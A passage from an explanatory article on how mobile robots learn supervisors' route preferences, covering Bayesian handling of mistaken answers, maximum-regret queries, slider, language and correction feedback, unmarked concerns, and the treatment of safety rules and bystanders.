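For four of the 31 participants, no set of weights fitted all their answers. The slow-zone example shows how this can happen. A supervisor lets the robot speed along one marked edge to save 30 seconds on the way to the assembly line, so the zone's weight is at most 30. On a trip from the loading dock, the same supervisor refuses to let it do so to save 40 seconds, so the weight is at least 40. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the feasible set is empty.

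An empty set proves that some answer departed from the user model, but Wilde and colleagues note that people can also depart from the model without emptying the set, so four is a minimum. Suppose a supervisor whose true weight is 45 clicks on the 30-second shortcut by mistake. The system then permanently discards every weight above 30, including the true one. On other trips the robot will speed to save 40 seconds, which the supervisor would have refused. The mistake stays hidden unless a later answer conflicts with it.

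### Treating answers as evidence

A remedy existed before the study appeared. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, assume that an answer agrees with the user's true costs only with some probability p, which must be above one half. An answer then makes some weights more likely without ruling out the others. If a user has compared the same two routes n times and chosen route i in k of them, the probability that route i really has the lower cost is

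1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2k))

With p = 0.9, one answer raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.9, and a contrary answer brings it back to 0.5. Only the difference between the number of answers on each side matters, so two answers against none give 0.988, while two against one give 0.9, the same as a single answer.

The system applies this reasoning to whole equivalence regions, the sets of weights that make the same route best. After each answer, it multiplies a region's probability by 0.9 if the whole region agrees with the answer, by 0.1 if the whole region disagrees, and by 0.5 if the region contains weights of both kinds. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the earlier worked example with three routes, starting from equal probabilities, the answers have this effect:

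| Latest answer | P0 is best | P1 is best | P2 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| P1 preferred to P0 | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| P2 preferred to P1 | 8% | 15% | 76% |
| P2 preferred to P0 | 1% | 10% | 89% |

The strict version ruled out every alternative to P2 after two answers, while the Bayesian version still has not done so after three. Wilde and his coauthors kept the strict model for the study with people partly because it needs fewer questions.

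To test the Bayesian version, Wilde and colleagues had people draw rules on the layout of a real industrial facility, then simulated users' answers, with about one in ten wrong. The three drawings produced 26, 41 and 52 constraints. Within 30 queries, the system gave the true region a probability above one half in 70% of trials. An established method that picks questions to remove the most volume from the space of weights did so in 40%, even though the simulated users answered according to that method's own user model. Regions differ greatly in size, so a question can remove a lot of volume and still leave nearly every candidate route possible.

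When one answer in five was wrong, the success rates fell to 42% and 20%. Misjudging p by 0.1 made little difference, which is useful because nobody knows a real supervisor's error rate in advance. But when three answers in ten were wrong and there were 52 constraints, the system made little progress in 20 queries, the number allowed in the study with people.

The method also assumes that mistakes are random and cancel out over repeated questions. But a supervisor may have a reason that the map doesn't contain. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a warehouse operator whose preferences differ between weekdays, and whose answers would therefore seem erratic. If such a reason leads someone to give the same answer three times, the formula raises the system's confidence to 0.999, even if the answer had nothing to do with the drawn rules. The Bayesian version also keeps a single weight for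 each slow zone, so if the supervisor minds speeding at only one end of a zone, the system will treat one of two sincere answers as an error.

### Why accurate weights are not enough

Even with reliable answers, a system can estimate the weights well and still choose a poor route. Ana, from the earlier example, has true weights of 1 and 2.5, so P2 is her best route, with a cost of 7. If the system estimates her weights as 1 and 1.9, it will choose P1, which has a cost of 7.5 under her true weights. A much less accurate estimate, 1 and 7, would lead it to choose P2.

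*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* measures this kind of error directly. The regret of a route is its cost divided by the lowest possible cost, both calculated with the user's true weights. Ana's regret is 7.5 / 7, or about 1.07, after the small error and 1 after the large one. For Ben, whose true weights are 1 and 7, P1 would have a regret of 12 / 7, or about 1.71.

The true weights are unknown, so the system works with pairs of plausible guesses. For each pair, it calculates how bad it would be to follow the best route for one guess if the other were true, and the reverse. It adds the two results, counting unlikely guesses less. The user then compares the two routes from the pair with the highest total.

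Such routes tend to be very different, so the questions are also easier to answer. In a simulated driving task, users gave the answer that matched their true costs with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for a method that picks questions by how much information they should provide about the weights. Wilde and colleagues also simulated a mobile robot on a map with 18 marked areas. The maximum-regret method found the best route in nearly all trials after five questions. After eight, the information-based method's routes still cost about 15% more than the best ones on average. Both methods estimated the weights equally badly, so better estimates don't explain the better routes.

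Wilde and colleagues next tested whether success in one situation predicts success in another. In the driving task, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and the user weighs features such as speed and distance to the other car. They simulated 40 users, made 200 estimates of each user's weights, and tried each estimate in five new traffic situations. The error in the car's behavior in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in its behavior in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. In a harder version with more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

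On the map with marked areas, neither error predicted anything about other journeys. The weight of an avoidance area matters only to routes that might cross it, whereas a preference for keeping a distance from other cars applies on every stretch of road. Finding the ideal route to the assembly line may therefore teach the supervisor very little about the trip from the loading dock to storage. Passive learning, in which answers about one journey change the routes for others, helps only where the journeys involve the same rules. This is a serious gap because the framework revises every journey after at most 20 questions. The simplest safeguard is to show the supervisor the new route for any journey that has changed.

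### When both routes are bad

Participants in the study sometimes disliked both routes on the screen and were frustrated at having to pick the less bad one. Others rejected an alternative that broke both a minor rule and a major one, although they would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone. Suppose such a route saves 60 seconds by speeding through a quiet slow zone and crossing an important avoidance area, using one marked edge of each. The refusal shows only that the two rules' weights add up to at least 60, not which rule is more important.

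Wilde and colleagues suggest asking users, after a choice, which feature mattered most, as Chandrayee Basu and others did in 2018. This would separate the two rules but complicate the interaction.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde next tried a slider, which users move toward the option they prefer to show how strongly they prefer it. A position halfway to the end means the difference between the options is half of what would make the user push the slider all the way. Any position short of the end gives the system an equation, which far fewer weights satisfy than the inequality it gets from a plain choice.

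In driving simulations, the slider improved learning with every method of selecting questions. Wilde and his coauthors then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later answers significantly better than ten choices that included an "about equal" option. But people found the slider slightly harder to use, and they did not rate the robot's final behavior significantly higher. The slider also does little for someone facing two bad routes, because its middle position means only that neither route is better. In the example with the minor and major rules, it would show more precisely how much the two rules matter together, but not how much each matters alone.

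People can explain their preferences in words. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, by Hirota, Yang and colleagues, appeared in November 2025 in the same journal as the Waterloo study. It addresses the weakness that the Waterloo participants noticed, which is that choices carry only a binary signal and don't let people explain themselves. The article builds on *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), which trained a system to represent robot movements and comparative remarks about them in a common form, so that it can use a remark both to improve the movement and to learn what the person wants. In studies with people, this approach earned ratings 23.9% higher on average than learning from choices and was 11.3% more time-efficient.

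With a method like this, the factory supervisor could say in one sentence that the robot may speed but not enter the avoidance area, which might otherwise take several queries to establish. The system would first have to learn how such remarks relate to routes on a floor plan, and places and their names differ from building to building.

### Concerns that nobody drew

All these forms of feedback are less useful when the map is missing a rule. Suppose the supervisor forgot to mark the floor outside a first-aid room. One route passes the door and takes 60 seconds, and another avoids it and takes 70. If no drawn rule applies to either route, their costs are 60 and 70 whatever the weights are. The system proposes only routes that are best under some set of weights, so it will never offer the slower one, even though the supervisor's choice of that route would reveal the missing concern.

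The framework's main limit as an answer to the value-specification problem is that it can correct the importance of concerns the user has stated but can't discover new ones. A contradiction between answers might indicate a missing concern, but it could equally come from a careless click.

Corrections can avoid this problem. Wilde, Kulić and Smith use no drawn rules in *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices* (2020). The system shows one route, and the user redraws the part they dislike. Each of 2,752 small cells on the map has its own weight, and the weights must make the corrected route preferable to the old one. Many sets of weights would do that, so the system favors weights that are close to neutral and similar in neighboring cells. One detour around a doorway can then teach the robot to avoid the surrounding floor as well as the exact path it had planned.

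After 20 simulated corrections on a map of the Waterloo campus, the median excess cost was 6% on the journeys used for learning and 7% on new ones. For a simpler method, which doubled the weights of cells the user had avoided and halved those of cells the user had chosen, the figures were 19% and 41%. The result is encouraging for journeys that nobody has reviewed, but the simulated users' preferences came in blocks of neighboring cells with equal weights, which suits a method that smooths its weights. Wilde and his coauthors left testing with real users for later.

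In his thesis, Wilde proposed combining these methods but did not build or test the combined system. Users could choose between two routes, redraw a route if both were bad, or edit their rules midway, as almost half the participants had wanted to do. Earlier answers would stay valid after an edit because the system could recalculate which rules each old route breaks. If no weights could explain a correction, the system would propose a new rule. In the first-aid example, the supervisor redraws the 60-second route as the 70-second one. No weighting of the existing rules can justify the extra ten seconds, so the system suggests a new avoidance area by the door. Wilde warned that users might reject proposals that were much too large or too small.

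Wilde has since worked mostly on other planning problems. In 2025, for example, he published an article with Shamak Dutta and Stephen Smith on planning routes for robots that collect measurements. His Dalhousie University profile still lists interactive frameworks that let inexperienced users teach robots.

Other researchers have made progress on preferences that change with the situation. The robot in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) takes feedback in ordinary language, works out the current context, and turns the feedback into readable rules for that context. It then converts the rules into weights on objectives such as efficiency, speed and distance from people and objects. This could help the warehouse operator whose preferences differ between weekdays. But the weights still apply to objectives that the designers chose, so they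 can't account for a concern outside that list. Merker, Walker and Bobu's method for asking about whatever a teacher neglected is similarly useful for concerns the robot can already represent.

### Safety rules and other people

Wilde and his coauthors meant to relax only rules that are not mandatory, but their cost function gives every drawn rule a finite weight. Once an answer has lowered that weight, a large enough time saving will outweigh it. A mistaken click could lower the weight of a speed limit in a pedestrian area, and passive learning could then apply the lower weight on trips that the supervisor never saw. The Bayesian version makes single mistakes less harmful, but a 90% probability that a safety rule matters still leaves the rule negotiable, which is not good enough. Deleting the forbidden edges from the graph before learning begins is safer, because no route can then use them,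 whatever the user answers.

The framework also learns from only one person, the supervisor, who sees the time saved. The people on the walkway have to live with the robot's new route, but their wishes count only if the supervisor thinks of them. *LEMUR* (2026) shows how a system might learn from people who disagree. One teacher wanted a simulated running robot to move fast, and another wanted it to move calmly and with little effort. The system used both teachers' choices to learn a set of behaviors that balanced the two wishes. The researchers played the teachers, so the experiment shows only that the approach can work with human answers. For the walkway robot, pedestrians would have to be among the teachers, and even with a full range of compromises, someone would still have to decide how much their comfort should count against a faster delivery.

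Leaving them out also makes mistakes harder to catch. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval often serves both to train a system and to evaluate it, so the two tend to fail together. A supervisor who overlooks a hazard when choosing between routes will probably overlook it again when approving the final one. The people who walk those aisles every day are more likely to notice it.
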